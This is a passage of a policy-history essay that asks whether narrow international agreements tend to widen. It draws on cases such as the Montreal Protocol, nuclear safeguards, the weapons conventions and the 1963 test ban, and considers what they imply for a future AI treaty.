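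They also concede that the theory presumes economically developed, democratic members. Haas (1961), in *International Integration*, had already asked whether others could imitate Europe's success, including at the United Nations. The United States and China fit the theory poorly. China is not a democracy, and each country sees the other as its main military rival, whereas the Community's six original members left their defence against outsiders largely to another organisation.

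Schmitter (2002), in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, thinks the normal result of international cooperation is "encapsulation", in which an organisation does its original job adequately, takes on no new tasks and leaves its members as sovereign as before. By his count there are hundreds of such organisations, if not thousands. He expects most organisations to reach this state long before they take on sensitive matters such as security, where a first AI treaty might well have to begin.

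Spillover is only one of several responses he considers if the original arrangement disappoints its members. Governments may instead give the organisation more authority over the same subject, which deepens the agreement without widening it. They may also set up separate bodies for the neighbouring problems, change nothing, or withdraw from their commitments.

On this account, governments reconsider the scope of an agreement when it disappoints them and have little reason to change one that works well. This is nearly the opposite of the argument from trust, in which success makes the parties more ambitious.

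### When governments merge regimes

A link between two problems doesn't always lead governments to handle them together. In *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, Johnson and Urpelainen (2012) argue that negative spillovers, where cooperation on one subject gets in the way of cooperation on another, encourage states to merge regimes, but positive spillovers, where it helps, do not. Most scholars had assumed that both kinds do. Johnson and Urpelainen tested their argument on environmental regimes.

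A likely reason is that states can often enjoy a positive spillover without doing anything about it, while a negative one continues until someone deals with it. If a register of AI chips also helped customs officers catch smugglers, nobody would need a joint treaty on AI and smuggling. Freer trade, by contrast, could increase the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) examines whether governments can offset this by putting environmental clauses linked to the Montreal Protocol into their trade agreements.

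If this theory holds for AI, people who hope a narrow agreement will widen should look for subjects that conflict with each other. A treaty restricting who could buy advanced chips would directly hinder any promise to share AI's benefits with poorer countries, so governments would have a reason to negotiate the two together. Tests for dangerous biological abilities and a hotline for military incidents might help each other only slightly, and could stay in separate agreements for decades.

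### People who gain, and people who can block

Somebody has to push for an extension, and Haas looked for those people in business associations, trade unions and political parties. He expected such groups to take their demands to a European body once it made some of the rules that affected them, and to ask for more if they had benefited. His colleague Leon Lindberg paid more attention to civil servants, who met so often in European committees that they might come to look for joint solutions by habit. Both also expected the Community's staff to promote extensions that would increase their own powers.

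An AI treaty could produce similar supporters. A company that had to test its models before release would want its foreign competitors, and perhaps the makers of other competing products, to face the same tests. Firms that sold monitoring equipment would want more sites monitored. This would matter only if these groups gained enough to make lobbying worthwhile and governments listened to them. Chinese companies and officials can lobby their government too, but they have less freedom to organise with American counterparts.

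Europe's experience was mixed even under good conditions. Schmitter admits that interest groups organised across borders more slowly and unevenly than he and others had expected, and that the European Commission pushed for integration only sporadically. When the wider public finally became involved, it more often opposed further integration than supported it.

Opponents need far less organisation if the agreement works by consensus, because a single member can block an extension. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of objecting to a new subject, independently of the others. An extension would then pass 90% of the time with two members, 36% of the time with 20, and less than 1% of the time with 100. Real governments trade favours and put pressure on one another, so the true figures would be less extreme. A veto is also very hard to remove, because any member can veto its removal.

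Members can use a veto against existing rules as well as new ones. Under the GATT, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Governments ended that in the WTO, but they still required consensus to appoint appeal judges. By December 2019, American vetoes had left the appeals body with one judge, and it needed three to hear a case.

### Relief and displacement

A narrow treaty may also reduce the demand for a wider one. After a frightening event, people demand action, governments sign something that deals with the most visible part of the danger, and the public turns to other matters. Politicians then face less pressure to deal with the rest. The 1963 treaty that ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere is a likely example, since it removed much of the fallout that had alarmed people and left both countries free to test underground.

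This can happen only if the public can't easily tell a partial solution from a complete one, which is plausible for AI. The effect is hard to prove in any particular case because attention to most dangers fades with or without a treaty. Schmitter similarly expects governments to settle on whatever arrangement meets their minimum common aims, then try to protect it from further change.

Displacement happens when rivals want something more general than the activity they have restricted. Two armies that agree to limit one weapon but still want an advantage can move their money and engineers to the next best one. The agreement achieves less if that substitute is nearly as good. Bearce and colleagues argue that after governments promised to lower their tariffs, they protected their industries in other ways, such as product regulations and undervalued currencies. Developers who faced a cap on large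 training runs might similarly put more effort into algorithms that need less computation.

Displacement doesn't always stop an agreement from widening. The parties may see that competition has moved to a substitute, decide that this defeats the purpose of their agreement, and restrict the substitute too, as Haas would have predicted. They are less likely to do so if one of them is ahead in the substitute and has a veto. The early signs look the same whether or not the agreement will widen, so an observer has to follow the case for some years to tell.

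### Admitting states one at a time

The most developed models of how agreements grow are about adding members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, asked why so many organisations start small when their founders eventually want nearly everyone to join. They argued that organisations that start small tend to end up with deeper cooperation than those that start with many members.

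A five-state version with invented numbers shows how the argument works. The members must all open the same share of their large training runs to inspectors. Each state has a share it would like everyone to adopt:

| State | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred share | 90% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 20% |

As in the model by Downs and colleagues, any change needs a two-thirds majority, which here means four votes out of five. If all five begin together with no inspections and raise the share inspected step by step, A, B, C and D support increases up to 40%. D does not support going higher, which leaves only three votes, so the share stays at 40%.

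If only A, B and C begin, two votes are enough to set the share. A and B raise it to 80%. C is outvoted but still prefers the agreement to none. When D and E join later, they and C want to lower the share, but they have three votes and need four, so it stays at 80%. Admitting the most eager states first has doubled the depth of the agreement.

The weak point is that D and E may have no reason to join. They would have to want something else that came with membership, such as access to chips, or come to favour inspections more. Until then the agreement doesn't cover them, which could be disastrous if D were one of the two leading AI powers.

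Downs and colleagues drew their evidence from the European Union and 20 environmental agreements. The European case fits their argument well. Six countries founded the Community, partly because others were unwilling to integrate as far, and integration deepened as more countries joined. But one organisation and 20 treaties are a small sample. Agreements that start small may also differ in other ways. For instance, their members may be neighbours who share a river or a sea and already cooperate closely.

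*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) argues in reply that the result depends on making every member do the same thing. If each state can take on a different duty, admitting a reluctant one doesn't require the keen ones to do any less. In the paper's numerical example, four states would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit two. A treaty among the first four reduces total pollution from 6 units to about 3.5, and a treaty among all five reduces it to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts its pollution by only a third, but this persuades most of the others to cut theirs further than they would in the four-state treaty.

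Gilligan assumed that if any invited state refused to join, there would be no treaty, at least for that round of talks. The fifth state in his example would have been better off staying outside while the other four cut their pollution. Real treaties seldom stop a state from doing this, a limitation he acknowledged. He also accepted that the trade-off is real where members need one common policy, as in a currency union. An AI treaty with a single compute threshold would be closer to that case, while one modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has two sets of duties, would be closer to his example.

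Later evidence is divided. Comparisons across agreements have found little sign that those with more founding members are shallower. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues call the supposed trade-off between depth and membership too simple, because depth has several parts. They expected specific duties, monitoring and enforcement to deter states from joining, and assistance, a secretariat and dispute-settlement procedures to attract them.

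Bearce and colleagues instead followed the same trade system over time, comparing trade between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012. In 1948, when the GATT had ten members, joint membership raised trade between two countries by about 20%. By around 1964, when it had some 60 members, they could no longer detect an effect. In 1995, when the WTO had 98 effective members, joint membership raised trade by nearly half, but this effect had also disappeared by about 2005, when the WTO had 148. A different statistical method showed no clear effect of the GATT at any size, though it also showed the WTO's effect declining.

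They blame consensus decision-making, which let each new member block new rules and made old ones harder to enforce. Their data can't fully establish this because membership grew almost every year. Anything else that gradually weakened the system, such as governments' move from tariffs to other trade barriers, would produce much the same pattern. They also note that the system could still deepen, since the United States and the European Community used their economic power to push through the agreement that created the WTO.

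### From new members to new subjects

None of this work directly tests whether an agreement on one subject spreads to another. Bearce and colleagues leave the range of issues an agreement covers out of their measure, and consider that range closer to depth than to membership.

The point about vetoes applies best to AI. Each new member of a consensus body can block new subjects, so a small group that wants its agreement to cover more should probably add those subjects before admitting reluctant states. Gilligan's point also applies, with some caution. If parties can take on different duties, a state that dislikes rules on one subject can accept lighter ones there and do more elsewhere, which gives negotiators more to trade.

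The ranking of states from keen to reluctant on one subject is a poor guide to their ranking on another. State E, which wants the fewest inspections of training runs, might be the keenest of the five on rules against biological weapons. So a coalition that worked well for the first subject may be the wrong one for the next.

### Small steps chosen for what they make possible

Some work on climate policy takes a more deliberate approach to starting small. In *A model of dynamic climate governance*, Urpelainen (2013) assumes that present politics don't allow an immediate solution to global warming. He suggests a series of feasible "small wins", guided by a "big dream" of a comprehensive regime. He says governments should choose each step for how much it increases their technical and political ability to do more later, and he applies this to agreements on technology and to climate finance from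 richer to poorer countries. A Stanley Foundation policy brief written after the 2015 Paris climate conference likewise calls breaking the problem into smaller units a crucial first step, partly because small groups of countries can then work on focused problems.

For AI, Urpelainen's model would favour joint work on inspection equipment over another declaration of principles, even if the declaration covered a graver danger. The equipment would make a later limit easier to verify, and a cheaper way to comply could turn some opponents into supporters. The model can guide the choice of steps, but it doesn't show that governments will take the next one. They may stop once the small win has given them most of what they wanted.

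### What each mechanism predicts

A wider treaty that follows a narrow one may owe nothing to it. Two governments whose relations are improving might sign both for that reason alone. The mechanisms leave different traces, however, and historians can look for them:

| Mechanism | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Parties add a subject after keeping a costly agreement | They add it after an agreement that cost them nothing, or soon after serious cheating |
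| Existing institutions | The same staff, equipment or procedures do the new work | Governments build a new body from scratch |
| Spillover | Officials complain that the first rules are failing because a linked subject is outside them, then add it | They add a subject when there was no such problem |
| Firms and officials who gain | These groups propose the extension and lobby for it | Governments extend the rules over their objections |
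| Easy subjects first | Parties restrict what they hardly wanted, and leave out what they valued | They later accept equally strict rules on something they valued |
| Relief of public pressure | Protest and press attention drop after the signing, and plans for more lapse | Attention falls just as fast where there was no treaty |
| Displacement | Spending on an unrestricted substitute speeds up after the agreement | It was already growing as fast before |
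| Vetoes | Most parties want an extension, and a few block it | Few parties wanted it anyway |

Trust and spillover should widen agreements at different times and to different subjects. If trust is the cause, agreements should widen after quiet years in which everyone complied, and the new subject needn't have much to do with the old one. If Haas and Schmitter are right about spillover, agreements should widen after a disappointment, to cover the subject that caused it.

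## Agreements that widened

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer controlled eight chemicals in 1987 and now controls more than a hundred. International nuclear inspections began with small reactors and later covered whole countries. A ban on biological weapons led, at least formally, to one on chemical weapons. The early agreements helped make later ones possible, but governments often acted only after a scientific discovery, a war or a hidden weapons programme had alarmed them.

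### From eight chemicals to more than a hundred

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) don't burn and aren't poisonous to people. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes how CFCs made refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans affordable by the 1960s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

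Governments signed a framework convention to protect the ozone layer in Vienna in March 1985, but it required no cuts in ozone-depleting gases. Finke explains that governments were too unsure of the right measures to commit to any, so they committed to research instead. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, covered five CFCs and three halons (gases used in fire extinguishers) and required industrial countries to halve their use of the CFCs by the end of the century.

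UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Amendments* lists five later amendments. Their main effects were:

| Amendment | What the parties did | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Agreed to end the use of CFCs and halons completely; added more chemicals; created a fund for poorer countries | Deeper and wider |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), methyl bromide (a pesticide) and others | Wider |
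| Montreal, 1997 | Required licences for trade in the chemicals | Deeper |
| Beijing, 1999 | Added one chemical; limited production of HCFCs | Mostly deeper |
| Kigali, 2016 | Added 18 hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but don't harm ozone | Wider |

In Mongabay's *Ever-evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021), the UN ozone official Megumi Seki calls this approach "start and strengthen". She credits the protocol's regular reviews of the science, the environmental effects and the available technology, which gave the parties a reason to revisit the rules. But the parties made nearly all their additions to the list of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1990 and 1992, soon after an international panel of scientists reported in March 1988 that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere too.

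Industry had also come to support regulation. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had long opposed it, but in 1986 the company came out in favour of international limits. It expected American rules that would bind it but not its foreign competitors. Within weeks of the 1988 report, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. It and a few rivals were developing substitutes, and a stricter treaty would create customers for them.

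Poorer countries had done little of the damage and wanted refrigerators too. According to UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol*, the fund that began work in 1991 helps developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting substances per person each year. A country of a billion people could use almost 300,000 tonnes and still qualify. The Centre for Public Impact puts total production at 1.2 million tonnes, so one such country could undo much of what the others achieved. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the London meeting had promised the money.

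Trade measures made it costly to stay out of the Montreal Protocol. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the protocol, and later imports of products that contained them. Suppose a country saves 10 units a year by keeping CFCs and earns 30 by selling refrigerators that contain them evenly across the world market. If the parties make up a quarter of that market, the ban costs the country 7.5 units and it stays out. If they make up half, the ban costs it 15 units and it is better off joining. Its own market then closes to the remaining outsiders, which gives them more reason to join.

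The Kigali amendment is the best evidence that a narrow start can itself lead to widening. Manufacturers had adopted HFCs as substitutes for CFCs and HCFCs, but many HFCs trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide, so the ozone treaty was adding to global warming. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed using the protocol to control HFCs, and the United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal. India and several other hot countries resisted because they expected to need far more air conditioning. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, and in 2016 the parties accepted the amendment, which gave different groups of countries different deadlines.

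No sudden disaster preceded Kigali. The agreement fits Johnson and Urpelainen's theory that states deal with two subjects together when cooperation on one gets in the way of cooperation on the other. The parties could also use the meetings, scientific panels and fund they already had. Birmpili (2018), in *Montreal Protocol at 30*, says the protocol's "solid yet flexible foundation" helped the negotiators. She worked for the protocol's secretariat and had reason to praise it, but some independent evidence supports her view. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change already covered HFCs, and governments still chose the ozone treaty when they wanted a worldwide limit. The extension was also fairly easy because chemical companies had replacements for HFCs to sell.

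### Nuclear inspections, from small reactors to whole countries

Governments first tried to control nuclear energy all at once. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for international safeguards, meaning inspections and other measures to keep nuclear energy from being used for weapons, and the United Nations took up the subject two months later. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea explain in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020) that political differences made agreement on an international body impossible. Countries that exported reactors and uranium therefore made their own arrangements with buyers, and some sent their own inspectors.

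The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over this work. Its first inspection rules, in 1959, covered a single Japanese research reactor that used Canadian uranium. IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) then set out a general system, but only for reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, their nuclear material, and small research facilities. A large power reactor today produces about 3,000 megawatts. Mines were exempt. The agency would write procedures for other facilities "as the probable need for them becomes evident" and review the system after two years.

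The agency kept to that plan, extending the system to large reactors in 1964, to plants that extract plutonium from used fuel in 1966, and to plants that make fuel in 1968. The nuclear industry was growing, and supplier countries increasingly wanted the IAEA to check what they had sold. No hidden bomb programme forced these extensions. They are a good example of inspectors taking on tasks similar to their old ones.

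Inspectors could still check only the material and facilities that a supplier or the country itself had put under safeguards. A country could import one reactor under inspection and legally build another that nobody inspected.

Governments closed this gap because they feared that many more countries would get nuclear weapons. Ireland had raised the danger at the UN in 1958, and France and China tested their first bombs in 1960 and 1964. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty that left the article on inspections blank. The final treaty, which came into force in 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. A committee of nearly 50 countries held 82 meetings to work out how to apply these safeguards.

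The earlier inspections made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to write. It assigns inspections to the IAEA and mentions the agency's existing system. The treaty aims to prevent the misuse of nuclear energy in general, but it applies inspections only to nuclear material. Carlson and colleagues think this was probably because inspectors could already verify material. The main reason for the treaty, though, was fear that more countries would get nuclear weapons, and its two main sponsors didn't have to accept the same inspections themselves. The treaty is also looser than the old system in one respect, because it lets a party use nuclear material to power a submarine, whereas the 1961 rules prohibited any military use of supplied items.

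In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly developing nuclear weapons. Iraq was a party to the treaty, and the IAEA had been inspecting its declared sites. The agency could check whether a declaration was accurate but had no procedures for finding out whether it was complete. It could in principle demand a special inspection anywhere in the country, but it hadn't known where to look. When the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused.

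The IAEA decided that it could take some new steps without further permission, such as inspecting declared sites unannounced and testing samples from them for traces of secret work. Other steps, including fuller declarations and access to places beyond declared sites, needed each country's consent. In 1997 the agency's board put these into a Model Additional Protocol. By May 2020 it was in force in 54 of the 63 countries that had both nuclear facilities and full safeguards agreements, while five had not negotiated one.

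The Additional Protocol mainly strengthened existing nuclear safeguards rather than widening what they covered. Countries already had to put all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, and the protocol gave inspectors better ways to find any they had hidden. VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, classes it as a reaction to Iraq. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme persuaded governments to grant inspectors access that they had not granted in two decades of routine inspections.

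Those two decades still affected what the IAEA could do with its new powers. Carlson and colleagues consider it fortunate that the agency had about 20 years to build its methods before it had to look for hidden programmes. All three spent much of their careers on safeguards, so they may value that period too highly. But if the agency had had no laboratory and few trained inspectors in 1991, it would have struggled to use the access it won.

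### Splitting biological from chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological and chemical weapons in war, came out of a conference on the arms trade. The original proposal covered only poison gas. Poland suggested adding germ warfare, according to the international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov (2021) in an introduction to the Biological Weapons Convention for the United Nations. After the Second World War, American and Soviet plans for general disarmament would have eliminated biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Those plans failed, and diplomats turned to smaller steps.

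In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, to come before one on chemical weapons. In a debate in the UK Parliament the following year, a minister, Lord Shepherd, gave two reasons: progress was more likely if governments dealt with the two subjects separately, and the consequences of biological warfare made it the more urgent subject. Britain therefore thought that severity and alignment of interests both favoured starting with biological weapons, so it didn't have to choose between them.

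Interests were closer on biological weapons because armies had less use for germs, which act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries still wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. On 30 March 1971 the Soviets submitted a draft on biological weapons alone. That day Michael Guhin told Henry Kissinger that the Soviets apparently expected the United States to ratify the 1925 protocol soon (*Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*). By August the two superpowers had presented identical texts.

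The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and its text describes the ban as a "first possible step" towards a ban on chemical ones. Article IX obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on chemical weapons. This promise probably made a separate biological treaty more acceptable to governments that had wanted one treaty to cover both.

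The chemical treaty took another two decades. A working group began in 1980, and in 1984 it was instructed to draft a treaty, according to a history of the talks reprinted by MR Online (2020). Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran during the 1980s, and in 1988 it killed thousands of Kurds with them at Halabja. Relations between the superpowers then improved, and they agreed to eliminate their stockpiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Three Decades of Chemical Weapons Elimination*. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and governments began signing it in January 1993.

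Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who visit military sites and ordinary chemical plants. openDemocracy says the rules for chemicals with both civilian and military uses were possible only because the chemical industry supported them. Companies accepted the cost and inconvenience because inspections could show that they weren't making weapons. The convention also limits trade with countries outside it. Parties may supply the most dangerous listed chemicals only to one another, according to the OPCW, which carries out the inspections.

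The biological ban probably did little to bring this about. The Soviet Union broke the convention on a vast scale, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992, so trust from kept promises can't be the explanation. The convention also had no inspectors to take on the new work, so governments had to create an organisation from scratch. The promise in Article IX kept chemical weapons on the agenda, but a similar promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has not led to nuclear disarmament. Iraq's attacks, the end of the Cold War and the support of industry seem to have mattered more. Suspicion of Soviet cheating may even have helped, by showing other governments that a ban without inspections was unreliable.

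Splitting the subjects still helped the world ban biological weapons about 20 years before chemical weapons, and a single treaty might have delayed both bans. But a joint treaty in the 1990s might have applied some of the inspections for chemical weapons to biological weapons too.

### Why biological weapons still have no inspectors

In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of experts to study ways to verify it. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995 and were close to a final text by 2001. On 25 July of that year the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the text even with changes. According to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, he argued that inspectors would have almost no chance of finding anything useful in countries that were violating the convention,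 and that their visits could expose American companies' secrets and the government's research on defences against biological weapons.

Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states will refuse inspections like these, which reveal a lot about countries that comply but would seldom catch a violation. Mahley may have exaggerated the problem. No other country at the talks rejected the protocol, and Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton would have embraced it. But the talks had long been bitterly divided, and once the United States had refused, other reluctant governments had no need to object openly.

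On the last afternoon of a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The Acronym Institute reports that the proposal angered other delegations, and the conference broke off. When it resumed a year later, it ended without a final declaration for the first time in the convention's history, according to the Arms Control Association. The group's mandate survived, but the negotiations did not restart.

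The science also makes biological inspections harder than nuclear ones. The IAEA's inspections are meant to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, which could be enough for one bomb even after processing losses. Bacteria have no equivalent amount, since someone can grow a large stock from a single vial. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) adds that the same equipment can produce medicines or weapons, and that more and more experts doubt real verification is possible. Chemical plants can also serve both purposes, yet inspectors visit them regularly. The chemical industry's support is probably an important reason for the difference.

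President Trump's promise in September 2025 of an AI system to verify compliance with the convention briefly raised hopes. Fluegel thought the promise valuable mainly as a sign that the United States might stop resisting stronger measures. When American officials explained the plan in Geneva that December, they listed ways AI could help countries fill in reports or detect outbreaks. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* points out that the officials hardly mentioned verification.

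A working group that has been trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention was meant to finish that month but did not, and Russia blocked the agenda of the meeting that was to receive its report. The draft report proposed another group to develop verification measures and consider making them binding, so even full agreement on the draft would only restart talks about inspections. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), after the August session the delegates had only five negotiating days left to finish before the next review conference, in 2027.

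### Do states almost always start narrow?

An article GCSP published in July 2026 argues that states almost always start governing a new technology with "narrow, practical risk reduction" rather than comprehensive rules, and that wider rules grow from there. It gives civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as examples, but doesn't describe how any of the three began.

Aviation contradicts the claim. Diplomats met in Paris in 1910 to write a general convention on flight but failed, partly because they disagreed over how freely foreign aircraft could enter a country's airspace. After the First World War, in which aircraft bombed cities, governments agreed on a broad convention in 1919. It gave each state control of the air above its territory, set common rules for registering aircraft, judging their fitness to fly and licensing pilots, and created a permanent commission. The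 Chicago Convention of 1944 replaced it with a similarly broad system. The main subject governments left out was which airlines could fly which routes, and they later settled most of that in deals between pairs of countries.

Nuclear safety, which is about preventing accidents rather than weapons, fits the claim better. The IAEA began publishing voluntary safety standards in 1958, and treaties in the 1960s dealt with compensation for accidents. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted two more treaties, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them respond. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed in 1994. The rules did start narrow and widen, but they widened only after reactors had been running for three decades and one had spread fallout across Europe.

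GCSP adds that aviation, the nuclear industry and public health bodies adopted quick reporting of incidents without waiting for treaties. Chernobyl suggests otherwise, because the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. The IAEA's 1961 safeguards rules had required countries to report a loss of inspected material within 48 hours, but that duty came from international agreements.

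Governments reached a narrow agreement on disease control only after trying a broader one. Delegates from 12 states met in Paris in 1851 and drafted common quarantine rules for plague, yellow fever and cholera, but few governments ratified them. The first lasting agreement, in 1892, dealt mainly with cholera on ships using the Suez Canal. Later agreements added other diseases, and by 1951 the international rules covered six. Over the next three decades the list shrank to three. In 2003 SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease, spread to more than two dozen countries. Two years later governments replaced the list with a duty to report any event that might become an international health emergency, whatever the disease.

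One unsettled subject has held up the rest of the newest addition, the Pandemic Agreement, for more than a year. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement in May 2025 but left the terms for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens to an annex, and governments can't sign the agreement until they settle the annex. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that a seventh round of talks on the annex ended in July 2026 without agreement. Developing countries want some assurance of access to the vaccines that companies make from the samples.

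The history supports a weaker claim than GCSP's. Governments often try for a comprehensive agreement first, as they did with nuclear energy in 1945 and disarmament in the early 1960s, and turn to a narrow one when that fails. Looking only at today's large regimes also overstates the chance that a narrow agreement will widen, because it leaves out the agreements that stayed narrow.

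## Agreements that stalled or moved the competition elsewhere

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. Governments took another 33 years to agree to ban underground tests too, and that ban is still not in force. An agreement on battleships in 1922 left rivals free to compete in cruisers, and one on missile launchers in 1972 left the superpowers free to compete in warheads. Later treaties limited cruisers and warheads, but only after the rivals had built many of each.

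### Three inspections or seven

The three powers had been negotiating a complete ban since 1958. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three visits a year in August 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

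The offer returned in December 1962, apparently through a misunderstanding. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account, Soviet officials came away from two informal conversations with the negotiator Arthur Dean, held without an interpreter, believing that Washington would accept two to four visits. Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven. In April, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past, they and the British proposed about 30 visits over seven years. That averages just over four a year, close to what the Soviets had offered.

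Better seismographs would have helped more than a few extra visits. Suppose the Soviet Union had 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing sites at random would find it 3% of the time with three visits and 7% with seven. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors to ten, three visits would find it 30% of the time. Daley points out that neither side's number of visits came from a technical expert.

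After the Cuban missile crisis, both superpowers wanted to ease tensions and calm public fear of fallout, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which would avoid the argument over inspections. On 15 July he told Western negotiators that he would allow no inspections at all. The American envoy Averell Harriman replied that his government would accept the limited ban "as a first step" towards a complete one, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet, American and British governments initialled the treaty ten days later.

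American officials planned to keep testing. In August, the month of the signing, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing more powerful underground tests.

### Where the tests went

The table combines totals from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* with yearly figures from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. The atmospheric count includes a few underwater tests.

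| | Atmospheric, to 1962 | Underground, to 1962 | Atmospheric, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 211 | 89 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 2 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

Countries carried out 550 nuclear tests through 1962, 50 in 1963 and 1,456 afterwards, including 11 by India, Pakistan and North Korea. The average rose from about 31 a year before 1963 to about 44 a year from 1964 to 1996.

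The three original parties complied with the treaty and never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The Soviet figures are the best evidence of displacement, since the Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests before the treaty. The American figures are weaker evidence, because the United States had already moved much of its testing underground. It carried out 57 underground tests in 1962 and averaged about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. The treaty allowed that programme to continue but doesn't seem to have sped it up.

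### Did the partial ban delay a complete one?

Some critics think the 1963 treaty wasted the best chance of a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Canadian group Science for Peace (1984) wrote that the failure to agree on inspections lost a chance to hold back neutron bombs, smaller battlefield warheads and missiles with several warheads. Once the superpowers had stopped spreading fallout, most of the public lost interest in nuclear tests, and much of the pressure for a complete ban disappeared.

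A complete ban was not available in July 1963, however, because Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer to allow inspections. The treaty could have delayed a complete ban only if continued protest would otherwise have produced one within the next few years. That is possible, but fear of nuclear war was also fading as the Cuban missile crisis receded, and the Vietnam War soon occupied many of the same campaigners.

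The next agreement did little to reduce testing. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to test weapons above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. This tightened the restrictions only slightly, because most tests were already smaller than that. American tests fell from 389 in the ten years before 1974 to 180 in the ten years after, though most of the fall came before the treaty. Soviet tests rose from 174 to 242 over the same period.

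Even this treaty took 16 years to come into force, because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the two governments then agreed on inspections. Relations had greatly improved by then, and the Soviet government accepted visits much like those Khrushchev had refused.

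At a conference in January 1991, other countries tried to turn the 1963 treaty itself into a complete ban by proposing an amendment to cover underground tests. The amendment failed because the United States and Britain opposed it, and each of the three original parties had a veto.

The more favourable view of the 1963 treaty is that it gave governments a habit of negotiating about tests and gave scientists time to solve the problem of detecting them. The strongest evidence for this is the Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in Geneva in 1976. Its members, who came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries, worked out how seismic stations around the world could share their records, then ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, they could build its monitoring system on methods that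 scientists from rival countries had tested together.

The 1963 treaty was only partly responsible. It did not require seismic checks, and experts from both blocs had already met in 1958 to discuss how to detect tests. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which gave seismologists hundreds of recordings to study, so leaving them out of the ban may have helped the science. Daley adds that the group worked within an established arms control system, which AI lacks.

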